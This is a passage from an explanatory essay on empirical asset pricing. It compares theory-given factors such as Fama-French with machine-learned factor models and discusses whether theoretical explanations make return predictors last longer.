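A predictive R² of only 0.50% was enough to produce a small, steady difference in returns between the two sides of the portfolio. Each side contains over 600 stocks, so most of the errors, which are specific to individual companies, cancel out. By contrast, stocks with higher Fama-French forecasts tended to have slightly lower returns.

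IPCA has a higher total R² than the autoencoder for every number of factors from one to six, although the gap is small (14.5% against 14.3% for the best autoencoder with six factors). This is surprising because both models train by minimizing the errors that total R² measures. The autoencoder is better at forecasting. With linear loadings and three factors, its predictive R² is 0.23%, the same as IPCA's. One hidden layer of 32 units raises this to 0.45%, and a second layer raises it to 0.50%. Nonlinear loadings therefore about double the predictive R², but they do little to improve the description of how stocks move together.

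The value-weighted advantage over IPCA is less certain. Over 30 years, the standard error of a Sharpe ratio of this size is about 0.2, if months are independent. The value-weighted gap of 0.33 is not much larger than that, while the equal-weighted gap is 0.90. With six factors and the same two-layer network, the value-weighted gap grows to 0.57. None of these figures accounts for trading costs, and the advantage of machine-learning forecasts in general shrank in 2017–2020.

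### How much of the gain comes from learning the factors?

The Fama-French model's loadings in this test are fixed between the yearly refits, a handicap unrelated to who chose its factors. Gu and colleagues attribute the model's poor results partly to this. Its total R² fell from 4.8% with the market factor alone to −6.1% with six factors. Adding factors can't hurt a model whose loadings are right, so these losses must come from loadings that were out of date or badly estimated.

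PCA's loadings don't depend on companies' characteristics either, and its results are nearly as bad. Although its factors are learned, its predictive R² is negative for every number of factors. The big improvement in the table is from PCA to IPCA, whose loadings do depend on characteristics. The comparison doesn't include the Fama-French factors with loadings of this kind, which a fair test of the factors alone would need.

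Gu and colleagues' scores on the 95 portfolios in xₜ offer a partial substitute. These portfolios swap stocks every month to keep their characteristics roughly constant, so their loadings change little and a model with fixed loadings is at less of a disadvantage. With three factors, the theory-given model predicts about as well as the learned ones, with a predictive R² of 0.93% for Fama-French, 0.88% for IPCA and 0.95% for the autoencoder. The theory-given factors fall behind in larger models, with 0.45% for Fama-French against 1.17% for the autoencoder at six factors. Even with three factors, they explain less of the portfolios' month-to-month movement (69.5% against 92.1% for IPCA). Still, the three-factor predictions mean that the −0.40 in the table doesn't show that size and value themselves predict poorly.

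The learned models also work on companies left out of training. Gu and colleagues split the stocks into those with odd and even identification numbers, trained a five-factor autoencoder on one half, and tested it on the other. Predictive R² on the even half was 0.52% after training on odd stocks and 0.54% after training on even ones. Total R² was about 13.6% for every combination of training and test halves. This shows that the network didn't memorize individual companies. It is weaker evidence about how the model would perform if the whole market changed, because both halves cover the same period.

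To see what drives the loadings and factors, Gu and colleagues set one characteristic at a time to zero and measured the drop in total R². About 20 of the 94 characteristics accounted for 90% of the total in the nonlinear versions. The most influential were measures of price trends, of how easily a stock trades, and of risk. Size ranked first, but book-to-market ratio, the basis of the value factor, ranked only twentieth. The results therefore support Fama and French's use of size, but the network makes little use of their other characteristic, book-to-market ratio.

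### Pricing errors

A factor model also implies that a portfolio's exposure to the factors fully explains its average return. Any average return left unexplained is the pricing error, or alpha. If alpha were reliably positive, investors could hedge away the factor risk and still earn a profit.

The conditional autoencoder has no intercept, so it leaves no room for a separate alpha. Any difference in expected returns has to come from loadings. This is how it imposes the no-arbitrage condition. Gu and colleagues then checked whether the condition held in the test data by counting how many of the 95 portfolios had alphas with a t-statistic above 3:

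| Model | Portfolios with t above 3 |
|---|---|
| Fama-French, five factors | 37 |
| PCA, five factors | 27 |
| Autoencoder, linear loadings | 20 |
| Autoencoder, one hidden layer | 8 |
| Autoencoder, two hidden layers | 8 |
| Autoencoder, three hidden layers | 9 |

The two-layer autoencoder's remaining errors were below 0.07% a month, but eight among 95 is still too many, since chance alone would produce fewer than one. The model is a much better approximation than the others, but the test rejects it as an exact description.

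The restriction didn't reduce accuracy. In the same data, the best pure forecasting model, which was free to use characteristics in any way, had a predictive R² of 0.40%, while the two-layer autoencoder with six factors reached 0.58%. Gu and colleagues conclude that characteristics predict returns because they reveal exposure to risks that investors are paid to bear. This conclusion goes slightly beyond the evidence. If investors misprice many similar stocks at once, those stocks will also move together, and a flexible model can represent the shared mispricing as a factor with a positive average return.

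### Training under the no-arbitrage condition

Chen, Pelger and Zhu (2020), in *Deep Learning in Asset Pricing*, use the no-arbitrage condition more directly, as the thing the network trains on. If there is no riskless profit, then there is a variable M, the stochastic discount factor (SDF), that prices all assets. M is high in bad times, when an extra dollar is worth more to investors, and low in good times. For the return r of any asset above the risk-free rate, and given what investors know at the time,

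E[M r] = 0

Suppose good and bad months are equally likely, and M is 1.2 in bad months and 0.8 in good ones. Stock A returns −2% in a bad month and 3% in a good one. Its average return is 0.5%, and E[M r] is half of (1.2 × −2 + 0.8 × 3), which is zero. The 0.5% is just enough to compensate for losing money in bad months. Stock B returns −1% in a bad month and 2% in a good one. Its average return is also 0.5%, but E[M r] is 0.2%. According to M, that average is higher than B's risk justifies, so either the market has mispriced the stock or M is wrong.

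Chen and colleagues write M as 1 − F, where F is the return on a portfolio of all stocks. The condition then implies a one-factor model, in which a stock's expected return is its loading on F times the expected value of F. The portfolio weights follow in theory from the averages and covariances of all stock returns, but nobody can reliably estimate the covariances of thousands of stocks, so a network computes the weights ω from each firm's characteristics and the state of the economy.

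The condition must hold for every portfolio that investors could form, and there are infinitely many. Chen and colleagues have a second network look for the ones that the current SDF prices worst:

min over ω, max over g, of (1/N) Σⱼ ‖E[(1 − F) rⱼ g(Iⱼ)]‖²

Iⱼ is the information about stock j and the economy, and g turns it into weights on stocks and months. If g is 1 for small stocks and 0 for others, the expression measures how badly the SDF prices small stocks. In training, the first network finds an SDF that makes each stock's average pricing error small, the second finds the g that gives the largest errors, and the first then adjusts the SDF to remove them. Repeating these steps brought no further improvement. In a later draft, Chen and colleagues relate the method to Hansen and Jagannathan's 1997 result that the candidate SDF with the smallest worst-case pricing error is also the closest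 to a valid SDF.

Chen and colleagues compare this with how the field has worked. One researcher proposes the five Fama-French factors, another finds that they misprice stocks with strong recent returns, and the first adds a momentum factor. In a small experiment, the second network repeated part of this history. Given only size and book-to-market ratio, it set small stocks with high ratios against large stocks with low ones, which is close to how Fama and French built their portfolios. It could hardly have found anything unrelated to those two characteristics, but nobody specified that it should combine them in this way.

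### Did the condition help?

Chen and colleagues' full model used 46 characteristics, 178 economic time series and about 10,000 stocks. They trained it on data from 1967–1986, validated it on 1987–1991 and tested it on 1992–2016. They compared it with a network that only forecasts returns and with a linear model fitted under the no-arbitrage condition.

| Model | No-arbitrage condition in training | Sharpe ratio | Return variation explained | Average returns explained |
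|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting network | no | 1.5 | 4% | 15% |
| Linear SDF with a penalty on weights | yes | 1.7 | 4% | 19% |
| Adversarial SDF network | yes | 2.6 | 8% | 23% |

The best portfolio of the five Fama-French factors had a Sharpe ratio of 0.8. The unconstrained network easily beat it with 1.5, but didn't beat the linear model with the condition, which had 1.7. With 25 years of data, the difference between the two models is within the margin of error, so "no better" is a safer reading than "worse". The gap between either of them and 2.6 is much larger than that margin.

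The results differ because the networks have different training objectives. Nearly all of the monthly variation in a stock's return comes from news that nobody could have forecast. A forecasting network minimizes squared errors, which consist mostly of this news, so it can easily fit noise. A network trained on the no-arbitrage condition uses averages, in which the news largely cancels, so the small predictable part is easier to detect.

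The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of training on pricing errors, because the adversarial model also uses a network with memory to condense the economic series into four states, which the forecasting network lacks. But without any economic data, its Sharpe ratio was only about 10% lower, still well above 1.5. Chen and colleagues also chose its settings to maximize the Sharpe ratio on the validation data, so its high Sharpe ratio partly reflects that choice. The other two columns are better evidence. Training on pricing errors doubled the share of variation explained, even though explaining variation wasn't the goal.

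More information didn't always help. Every model's out-of-sample Sharpe ratio collapsed when Chen and colleagues gave the models the latest values of all 178 economic series without condensing the series first. Fit to the training data was a poor guide to performance on new data, since the adversarial model's annualized Sharpe ratio in training was 9.3.

The learned SDF differs from the Fama-French factors mostly in how it combines characteristics. Most characteristics have a nearly linear effect when taken one at a time, which helps explain why simple factors have done so well. All of the models in the table accurately price portfolios sorted by size or book-to-market ratio. They differ on recent returns and on combinations of characteristics, such as low past-year returns together with high returns last month. In the test years, the tenth of stocks with the highest loadings on the learned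 SDF earned about 39 percentage points a year more than the tenth with the lowest, in equal-weighted portfolios, and the five Fama-French factors explained essentially none of that gap.

### Theory as a constraint and theory as a list

Economic theory enters these models either as a list of the factors that matter, such as the market, size and value, or as a constraint that any correct set of factors must satisfy. The constraint doesn't specify the variables. Similarly, an engineer might require a learned model of a machine to conserve energy without specifying which quantities it should track.

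In the results of Chen and colleagues, the no-arbitrage constraint helped prediction, while the fixed list of factors did badly. The linear SDF and the five-factor portfolio are both linear, but the linear SDF can draw on 46 characteristics and the portfolio is limited to five factors. The conditional autoencoder fits this pattern too, since it imposes a no-arbitrage restriction without a fixed list. So a learned factor can diverge from the experts' factors while obeying their theory, and an auditor who treats the list as the theory would reject the models that follow the theory most closely.

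A constraint can also be tested on factors that nobody has interpreted. For example, the count of pricing errors above required 95 portfolios and a threshold, but nobody had to say what the autoencoder's second factor means. Passing this test doesn't prove that the factors are the right ones, since many different sets of factors could leave small errors on the same portfolios.

### Is the unconstrained network a fair opponent?

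Later work gives a reason to doubt part of the case for constraints. The forecasting network in Chen and colleagues' comparison used a design that Gu, Kelly and Xiu published in 2020, and better designs now exist. In *Residual Learning in Empirical Asset Pricing*, Peng and Wang (2026) trained networks that forecast returns directly, without latent factors or an economic condition. They used 153 characteristics and eight economic series, and tested on returns from February 1987 to December 2023.

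Their question was why deeper networks had done worse than shallow ones in finance. In principle this shouldn't happen, because an added layer could pass its input on unchanged. In practice, ordinary training has trouble finding that solution. A residual network makes it easy by adding each layer's output to its input:

h_d = h_{d−1} + g_d(h_{d−1})

If layer d has nothing useful to contribute, g_d only has to be zero. Peng and Wang trained versions with 1 to 20 hidden layers, averaging ten random seeds for each, and report these value-weighted Sharpe ratios:

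| Network | Shallow (1–5 layers) | Medium (6–10) | Deep (11–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard feedforward | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Standard with residual connections | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Tailored feedforward | 1.84 | 1.47 | 0.89 |
| Tailored with residual connections | 1.92 | 1.94 | 2.07 |

Deep networks do much better with residual connections (2.07 against 0.89). Without them, some of the deep standard networks failed completely and gave every stock the same forecast. But depth adds only 0.15 to the ratio (2.07 against 1.92). Tailoring, a set of changes to how the network normalizes its inputs, avoids overfitting and updates its weights, adds more. Among shallow feedforward networks, it raised the ratio from 0.94 to 1.84.

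If tailoring, a change in training that involves no economics, can nearly double the Sharpe ratio of an unconstrained network, then some of the advantage that Chen and colleagues credit to the no-arbitrage condition may come from comparison with a poorly trained network. The two papers use different data, years and portfolios, so comparing their Sharpe ratios can't show whether this is the case. A direct test would run the tailored network and the adversarial SDF on the same returns.

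### Finding features and pricing them

*Large and Deep Factor Models* (Kelly, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2026) supports a narrower role for theory. It argues that a network trained to build an SDF both finds useful combinations of characteristics (features) and sets how much weight each has in the portfolio. To separate these two jobs, Kelly and colleagues first train the network in the usual way. Then, for each of the network's weights, they calculate how much the portfolio's position in every stock would change if that weight changed slightly. Each set of changes defines a portfolio whose return is a factor, so their preferred network, which has 100,097 weights, yields 100,097 factors. Finally, they discard the network's own portfolio and combine the factors using the standard formula for the best trade-off between average return and risk.

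The benchmark was a network whose hidden weights are random and never change, so it has learned no concepts. It uses the data only to combine its 25,000 random features. Across all but the smallest US stocks, this network had a Sharpe ratio of 3.7, compared with 3.8 for the best fully trained network. A high Sharpe ratio is therefore poor evidence that a model's internal features mean anything, because enough random features can do almost as well.

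Random features still couldn't reproduce part of the trained network's returns, and the explicit formula made better use of what training had found. Among the largest companies, the Sharpe ratio was 1.3 with random features and 1.6 with the learned features and the formula. In the next size group, the figures were 1.6 and 1.9. The learned features also concentrated the useful information in fewer components. In one comparison, their first 15 principal components gave a Sharpe ratio of 3.8, compared with 2.3 for the first 15 from random features.

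Part of the improvement over the raw network may come from averaging. Kelly and colleagues averaged the new portfolios over estimation windows from one to 30 years, but trained the raw network on five years at a time. The random-feature model used the same averaging as the new portfolios, so comparing those two is fairer.

The learned factors also fit an older theory more closely. In consumption-based models, investors demand higher returns from assets that do badly when future consumption is low. Kelly and colleagues correlated each SDF with two measures of consumption risk. They first reduced the SDFs built from learned and random features to their two main components, but left the raw network's SDF unchanged. In absolute value, the correlations were about 0.3 and nearly 0.5 for the learned features with the explicit formula, and about 0.1 and 0.2 for the alternatives. The link was weaker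 without the reduction to two components. Still, the network received no consumption data, so the result is some evidence that unfamiliar-looking factors can track a quantity economists already had reason to care about.

### Risk, mispricing and the recent models

The conditional autoencoder attributes all predictable returns to factor exposure. Other models leave room for mispricing and estimate how much there is. Liu (2021), in *Deep Learning for Conditional Asset Pricing Models*, a paper that circulated more widely only in 2025, uses three connected networks with memory, one each for mispricing, loadings and the expected return on the factor:

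rᵢₜ = α(zᵢₜ) + β(zᵢₜ)λ(z̄ₜ, mₜ) + εᵢₜ

Here z̄ₜ is the average of the characteristics across firms and mₜ is the state of the economy. Liu reports a predictive R² of 4.38% and a value-weighted Sharpe ratio of 1.93 on test data from 2011 to 2019. Without the mispricing network, the R² falls to −0.79% and the Sharpe ratio to 1.77.

The 4.38% is hard to believe. It is more than seven times Gu and colleagues' best figure. In their data, a single factor explained only about 11% of the variation in individual returns even when the model was given the factor's value for the same month, so forecasting 4.38% would mean predicting a large part of the market's movements. The benchmarks also look weak, with an ordinary feedforward network scoring −101.7%. Liu's formal test for mispricing treats each stock in each month as a separate observation. Because stocks move together, this greatly overstates the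 test's certainty. The Sharpe ratio depends only on how the model ranks stocks, and it barely changes when the mispricing network is removed.

Liu also mentions that the 90 characteristics in the model come from papers dated between 1977 and 2016. This matters for the other tests as well, because a test that starts in 1987 may use a characteristic that a researcher first noticed decades later, after looking at the same returns. The choice of inputs is therefore not entirely out-of-sample, even though the models' weights are.

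*Graph-Informed Deep Factor Model for Statistical Arbitrage* (2026) reviews the line of models from IPCA to the adversarial SDF and points out another limit. In most of them, a stock's loadings depend only on its own characteristics, so they can't represent how a supplier's prospects may depend on the health of its customers. In *Conditional Asset Pricing Transformer*, Fu, Kong and colleagues (2026) use attention, the mechanism behind large language models, to let every firm's characteristics inform the forecast for every other firm. They then estimate loadings by running PCA on the forecast errors of recent months. They treat the part of the forecast that the loadings can reproduce as payment for risk, and the rest as mispricing. This split doesn't depend on how the factors are rotated, but it does depend on how many there are, because a missing factor would show up as mispricing.

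With five factors, a portfolio built on the mispricing part had a Sharpe ratio of 0.85 after trading costs. An earlier deep model that uses only each firm's own characteristics reached at most 0.69, and IPCA, the linear model from 2019, reached 0.67. So in November 2026 IPCA was nearly level with one deep successor and not far behind the other.

Other recent models use factors that an economist would be even less likely to recognize. *Scaling Conditional Autoencoders for Portfolio Optimization via Uncertainty-Aware Factor Selection* (2025) raises the number of factors to as many as 50 and keeps those whose returns the model can forecast with the least uncertainty. *Attention Factors for Statistical Arbitrage* (2025) learns the factors together with the trading rule and reports a Sharpe ratio of 2.3 after costs on 24 years of daily returns for the 500 largest US stocks. Its factors serve both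 to describe how stocks move together and to make the trading rule profitable, so a high Sharpe ratio is better evidence that the factors and rule work together than that the factors describe the market.

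## Does a theoretical explanation make a factor last longer?

In the most direct test on stock returns, predictors with a theoretical explanation lasted no longer than predictors that a computer found by brute force. This result counts against an old argument in economics for preferring a factor with an explanation, even when a learned factor has the better forecasting record. The argument is that a record covers only the conditions in which it was collected. If people later behave differently, some patterns will disappear, and a good theory should identify which ones.

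### The Lucas critique

The best-known version of the argument comes from the economist Robert Lucas, who in 1976 criticized how governments used statistical models to choose policies. The models relied on relationships estimated from past data. Lucas pointed out that these relationships result from people's decisions, which depend partly on the government's policy. A new policy therefore changes the relationships that the government used to choose it.

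Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation is what people expected, and falls by one point for each point of unexpected inflation, because firms mistake a general rise in prices for stronger demand for their own goods:

u = 5 − (π − πᵉ)

Here u is unemployment, π is inflation and πᵉ is expected inflation. For decades people expect 2% inflation, while actual inflation varies between 1% and 3%. An analyst who ignores expectations finds that u = 7 − π fits every year perfectly. The government wants 3% unemployment, so it raises inflation to 4% and keeps it there. The analyst's equation works until people start to expect 4%. Unemployment then returns to 5%, while inflation stays at 4%.

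The first equation still holds after the change, because it describes how firms respond to a surprise. Lucas wanted models built on things that policy does not change, such as people's preferences and the constraints they face. An ordinary out-of-sample test would not have revealed the flaw in the analyst's equation, since the test data would have come from the same decades of stable expectations. The equation failed under distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. In this case, using the model caused the shift.

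The same reasoning applies to stocks. If a stock earns a high return because it does badly in recessions, when investors most need money, the return is a payment for risk and should continue as long as investors dislike recessions. If it earns a high return because investors misread its accounts, the return should disappear once enough of them notice. John Cochrane accordingly advises readers of his asset-pricing textbook to look for "the fundamental macroeconomic sources of risk" if they want factors that hold up out of sample. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, call this "Cochrane's hope" and test it. (Andrew Chen, the first author, is not the Chen of the adversarial SDF network.)

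### What a theory would have to do

Chen and colleagues split a predictor's average return into a stable part μ and a temporary part ε:

return in the original sample = μ + ε₁

return afterwards = μ + ε₂

Nobody can forecast ε₂, so only the stable part, μ, carries over. A theory helps if, among predictors with the same return in the original sample, those the theory supports have a higher μ on average. Suppose two groups of predictors both earned 1% a month in their original samples. If μ averages 0.8% in the group with a theory and 0.5% in the other, the first group will keep 80% of its return on average and the second 50%.

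The number of candidates doesn't appear in this condition. Chen and colleagues argue that a smaller set is no better unless its members have a higher μ, although many researchers believe that theory protects against flukes by limiting how many patterns one can try. To illustrate this, they ran a deliberately meaningless search, in which they grouped stocks by the first, second or third letter of their ticker symbols and formed 3,160 strategies from pairs of groups. The strategies that had looked best earned about nothing afterwards. A search of accounting data did far better, although it covered nearly ten times as many candidates. In practice, however, number and quality are rarely independent, because a researcher who keeps adding candidates will probably run out of good ones.

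### Published predictors against mined ones

A predictor in this literature is a company characteristic, such as asset growth, that forecasts returns. Investors can turn it into a portfolio much like the Fama-French value factor by buying the tenth of stocks that rank highest on it and selling short the lowest tenth, or the reverse. The published predictors come from a catalogue of about 200 that Chen and Zimmermann compiled from academic journals.

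For comparison, Chen and colleagues generated 29,315 accounting ratios by a mechanical rule. They divided each of 242 items, nearly all from companies' annual accounts, by each of 65 items. They did the same with the yearly change in each of the 242 items, and dropped duplicates. The rule uses almost no economics beyond avoiding denominators that are often zero or negative.

For each published predictor, they selected every ratio whose strategy had an absolute t-statistic above 2 over the original paper's sample period. About 6,000 ratios passed each time, compared with about 1,300 expected by chance if the ratios contained no information. They then rescaled every strategy to earn 100 basis points (1%) a month in that period and compared the returns afterwards.

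In the June 2024 version of the paper, published predictors kept 53% of their return and mined ones kept 51%, a difference of 2 basis points a month. Returns in the two groups also followed similar paths, climbing towards the end of the original sample, falling for about five years and then levelling off.

The result changed little when Chen and colleagues tested whether the mined strategies were stronger to begin with or were essentially the published ones. For the first test, they kept only mined strategies whose original t-statistics were within 10% of the published predictor's and whose average returns were within 30%. For the second, they also dropped any that had a correlation above 0.10 with the published strategy.

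The most famous predictors don't stand out as a group either. The quantitative trader Varma, in *The Emperor Has No Alpha*, gives the comparison for size from the December 2025 version, and the other two rows also appear in an earlier draft:

| Published predictor | Return after the sample, % a month | Similar mined strategies, % a month |
|---|---|---|
| Book-to-market ratio (Fama and French, 1992) | 0.61 | 0.65 |
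| Momentum (Jegadeesh and Titman, 1993) | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Size (Banz, 1981) | 0.15 | 0.42 |

### What mining would have found in 1980

Chen and colleagues also ran the search using only returns from 1963 to 1980. By 1980, researchers had published just six of the predictors in the catalogue. The strongest predictors the search found included growth in assets, inventories, debt and common stock. Companies where these grew fast later earned low returns. Finance journals later published papers on all of these themes, reporting effects in the same direction. The best-known paper on accruals (profits that a company has booked but not yet received in cash) appeared in 1996, and papers on investment and share issuance followed in 2004 and 2008.

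From 1981 to 2004, the strategies still earned about as much on average as they had before 1981, although nobody had offered a reason why they should. After 2004, they earned only about 40% as much.

This simple search still relied on expert knowledge. Accountants had already decided that inventories, debt and capital spending were worth recording separately, and the ticker experiment shows how much the results depend on that choice of data. Chen and colleagues also sorted the results into themes by hand, with access to the later literature. The mined predictors are ratios of familiar quantities, unlike the activations of a neural network. The test is therefore better evidence on whether a recognizable predictor needs an explanation than on whether a predictor needs to be recognizable.

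### Predictors that economists attribute to risk

Cochrane's advice concerns risk, but a catalogue of all published predictors includes other kinds of explanation, so Chen and colleagues checked how each original paper explained its finding. Of the 199 predictors in the June 2024 version, the papers attributed 18% to risk and 59% to mispricing (errors by investors). They left the other 23% uncertain, and Chen and colleagues call this group agnostic. It includes the size effect, which Banz reported in 1981, acknowledging that the reason for it was unclear. In a later revision with 173 predictors, 34 are based on risk, 105 are based on mispricing and 34 are agnostic.

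In that revision, risk-based predictors lost 66% of their return after the original sample and the others lost 43%. The 23-point gap has a standard error of about 15 points, so it could easily be luck. But there is strong evidence that risk-based predictors do fade.

More rigorous theory didn't help. Only 24 of the 173 predictors came with a mathematical model. Among these, average returns after the original sample period were lower for dynamic models than for simple ones, and lowest for models calibrated to match real data. One calibrated model, by Selale Tuzel, implies that companies owning a lot of real estate are riskier and should earn more. It matches many features of the US economy, but its predictor earned 0.08% a month between 2005 and 2023. Only six predictors have calibrated models, which is too few to show that rigour does harm.

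The labels might be too crude, so Chen and colleagues also estimated how much of each predictor's original return the Fama-French factors could explain as a reward for risk. Under the five-factor version, the few predictors with about 75% of their original return explained by these factors still lost roughly 40% of that original return. That is a somewhat smaller loss than average, but Fama and French published this version in 2015, after most of the predictors had appeared, so they had the benefit of hindsight.

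### How the finding changed between versions

The result for risk-based predictors has changed between versions of the paper. In an early version, Chen and colleagues reported that these predictors lost 65% of their return after publication, compared with 50% for the rest. In the version for the 2024 meeting of the American Economic Association, all groups lost about 50%. In the June 2024 abstract, they again reported that risk-based predictors did worse than the others, and concluded that peer review "systematically mislabels mispricing as risk".

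That charge does not appear in the abstract of the latest version, from December 2025. In it, Chen and colleagues report that published and mined predictors both keep about 50% of their predictability, that this holds for research with risk or equilibrium foundations, and that only agnostic research shows signs of doing better. Economics blogs discussed this version in early 2026, and Varma lists some of its figures. Published predictors kept 56% of their raw return and mined ones about 50–51%. After adjusting for market exposure, they kept 60% and 52%, but after adjusting for the three Fama-French factors and momentum, the mined predictors did better.

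There are only 34 risk-based predictors and their returns are noisy, so changing the sample or the method can easily move the estimate by ten or fifteen points. The evidence that risk explanations make a predictor fade faster is therefore weak, but they don't make it last longer in any of these versions.

Agnostic research may also have done well because of the type of data it uses, not because it lacks a theory. Several agnostic predictors use past returns, such as the recent performance of a company's industry, and some of these have done very well. The mined ratios come from accounting data and include no such predictors, which Chen and colleagues suggest as a possible reason for the difference between the two groups.

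### Why predictors fade

Some of the loss comes from luck in the original sample, and some comes from investors trading on published findings. R. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff studied 97 published predictors in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016). Returns were 26% lower between the end of the original sample and publication, and 58% lower after publication. Few investors would have known about a finding before it was published, so McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper limit on the effect of luck and searching. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors trading on what they had read. This is close to what Lucas described, since publishing the pattern changed the behaviour that produced it.

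The mined predictors complicate this account because they faded about as much as the published ones, even though most of them had never been published. Many belong to themes that investors could have learned about from journals, but excluding the mined predictors most similar to published ones made little difference.

A general change in markets may also explain the decay. The original samples ended in early 2000 on average, and high-speed internet, which made company data cheap and trading fast, became widely available around 2004. Returns fall by half or slightly more whether one splits them at the end of each paper's sample or at the end of 2004. In one regression that allowed for a separate drop after 2004, Chen and colleagues estimated that drop at 57 points. For predictors not based on risk, the end of the original sample accounted for only 3 more points, with a standard error of 13.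 On this estimate, most of the decay affected old and new predictors at the same time, which would explain why the published and mined groups look so similar.

The data can't settle the question for any single predictor. A typical strategy's monthly return has a standard deviation of 3.5%, so its five-year average has a standard error of 0.45%. The average was only about 0.7% before the decay.

### Does this count against theory?

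Lucas's argument is about correct theories, but the test covers explanations that journals accepted between 1973 and 2016. An author who finds a pattern and then looks for an explanation will often find one whether or not the pattern will last. Chen and colleagues don't object to finding the pattern first, since quantum mechanics began as an attempt to fit puzzling data. In their model, the order makes no difference as long as the theory favours patterns with a higher μ. Their results indicate that theory generally didn't favour such patterns in this literature.

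A factor's premium could shrink after publication even if the theory that attributes it to risk is correct. Chen and colleagues reason that publication should strengthen a true risk premium, because investors who learn that a stock is risky will sell it, which lowers its price and raises its future return. The investment firm Alpha Architect objects that publication may also attract investors who are willing to bear the risk in exchange for the premium, and their buying would reduce it. Both effects are possible, so decay alone doesn't prove that journals mistook mispricing for risk.

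The test also covers only one predictor at a time, as Chen and colleagues note in the conclusion to the latest version of the paper, which the blogger himaginary (2026) reproduces. The paper only touches on which predictors move together and which ones others can replace, though these are the important questions for strategies that combine many predictors. It also does not test neural networks that learn their own factors.

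Within those limits, the finding removes one common reason for favouring an expert's factor over a learned one, the assumption that a variable will be more stable because a respected journal has published an explanation for it. Theory can still be a useful constraint, as it was for the models trained on the no-arbitrage condition.

### Why a good fit doesn't confirm the explanation

Kozak, Nagel and Santosh (2018) argue in *Interpreting Factor Models* that investor error would also produce a few factors that explain both how stocks move together and what they earn on average. If they are right, finding such factors doesn't establish the expert account, in which the factors are risks and the average returns are payment for bearing them.

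Suppose every difference in expected returns in a market comes from sentiment, meaning that some investors like certain stocks too much and overpay for them. Arbitrageurs trade against these errors when the profit justifies the risk. Now suppose sentiment gives two portfolios an extra return of 3% a year. The first is well hedged and has a volatility of 1%, so its Sharpe ratio is 3. Arbitrageurs can earn the extra return with little risk, so they buy until it is almost gone. The second holds stocks that rise and fall together, so its volatility is 15% and its Sharpe ratio is 0.2. Arbitrageurs leave most of this error in place because correcting it would expose them to large losses.

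The remaining errors are therefore those that line up with the main shared movements in returns. An economist who extracts those movements, by PCA or by sorting stocks on characteristics, will find that a few factors explain average returns well, even if investor error caused all the differences in average returns. This holds as long as stocks share large common movements and at least some arbitrageurs are active.

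Kozak and colleagues conclude that tests of this kind of factor model can't distinguish between theories of investors' beliefs. Neither can tests of whether a stock's return depends on the company's characteristics or on the stock's covariances, meaning what it moves with. If sentiment favours a certain type of company and those companies' stocks move together, both characteristics and covariances will predict returns. The conditional autoencoder's small pricing errors therefore don't show that its factors are risks.

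The argument applies both to factors that experts chose and to factors that a network learned. To decide between risk and error, researchers need evidence from outside the factor model, for instance on what investors believe and worry about. Chen and colleagues cite surveys of finance professionals, millionaires and tenured finance professors, and report that the risks emphasized in peer-reviewed research mattered little to these people's decisions. People may not know why they invest as they do, but these surveys give the risk explanations little support.

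## When does a learned model's advantage fade or prove to be an artefact?

Learned models beat the Fama-French factors over 1987–2016, but much of their profit came from small stocks that are expensive to trade. For one well-known group of networks, most of the profit also disappeared in the four years after the original test ended. In a separate dispute about forecasting the whole stock market, a model with 12,000 parameters did little more than average the last 12 months of returns.

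### The first four years after the test

Gu, Kelly and Xiu developed their 2020 forecasting networks on data that ended in 2016. These networks forecast each stock's return directly and are separate from the conditional autoencoder. For a dissertation, Gu later ran the same procedure on the 48 months from January 2017 to December 2020, still refitting the models as the data grew. The Sharpe ratios below are for value-weighted portfolios that buy the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and sell short the lowest tenth.

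| Model | Predictive R², 1987–2016 | Predictive R², 2017–2020 | Sharpe ratio, 1987–2016 | Sharpe ratio, 2017–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, three variables | 0.16% | 0.20% | 0.61 | −0.17 |
| Linear, all variables, with penalty | 0.11% | 0.33% | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.34% | 0.21% | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Network, three hidden layers | 0.40% | 0.24% | 1.20 | −0.23 |
| Network, four hidden layers | 0.39% | 0.25% | 1.35 | 0.03 |

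In the new period, the four-layer network's lead over the three-variable model (size, book-to-market ratio and past-year return) shrank from 0.23 percentage points of R² to 0.05. A linear model that had been among the worst in the old period had the best R² in the new one.

Four years of returns give only a rough estimate of a Sharpe ratio. The standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of years, or about 0.5 here. The four-layer network's true ratio in 2017–2020 could therefore have been anywhere from about −1 to 1, a range that includes zero and half the old figure but not the old figure. Allowing for the uncertainty in both periods, the drop of 1.32 is about 2.5 standard errors.

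Some of that drop is unsurprising, because the four-layer network had the highest Sharpe ratio of the five networks in the old period, probably with a bit of luck. But the average across all five fell almost as far, from 1.21 to 0.06. The Sharpe ratio of the equal-weighted version of the four-layer portfolio fell proportionally less, from 2.45 to 0.68.

These results don't show that simple models are more durable. The three-variable portfolio lost money while its R² rose, so returns and R² can give conflicting results over a few years. The networks may have suffered from the same general decline after 2004 that weakened both published and mined predictors, or from four unusual years. We can't tell which from 48 months of data.

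### How much depends on small stocks

An accurate forecast may be of little use if it works only for stocks that investors can't trade cheaply. In *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions* (2023), Avramov, Cheng and Metzker report that deep-learning strategies make much of their profit from stocks that are hard to arbitrage, and in volatile markets. According to the *Internet Appendix to Machine Learning versus Economic Restrictions*, the three-layer forecasting network earned 1.58% a month in value-weighted portfolios of all stocks from 1987 to 2017, and 1.04% without microcaps, the smallest companies. Excluding microcaps cut the 1987 sample from 5,320 firms to 1,928.

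The drop is larger after subtracting what the portfolio's loadings on six familiar factors (the five Fama-French factors and momentum) would have earned. The remaining return is 0.99% a month with all stocks and 0.35% without microcaps, the latter with a t-statistic of 1.7. So among larger companies, an investor could have earned about two thirds of the network's profit by holding the theory-given factors in the right proportions.

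Avramov and colleagues also compare IPCA, the linear latent-factor model, with the conditional autoencoder. Their strategy buys stocks that a model expects to beat the market and sells short the rest. The returns are in percent a month:

| Model | All stocks | Without microcaps | Firms with a credit rating | Rated firms, no downgrades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
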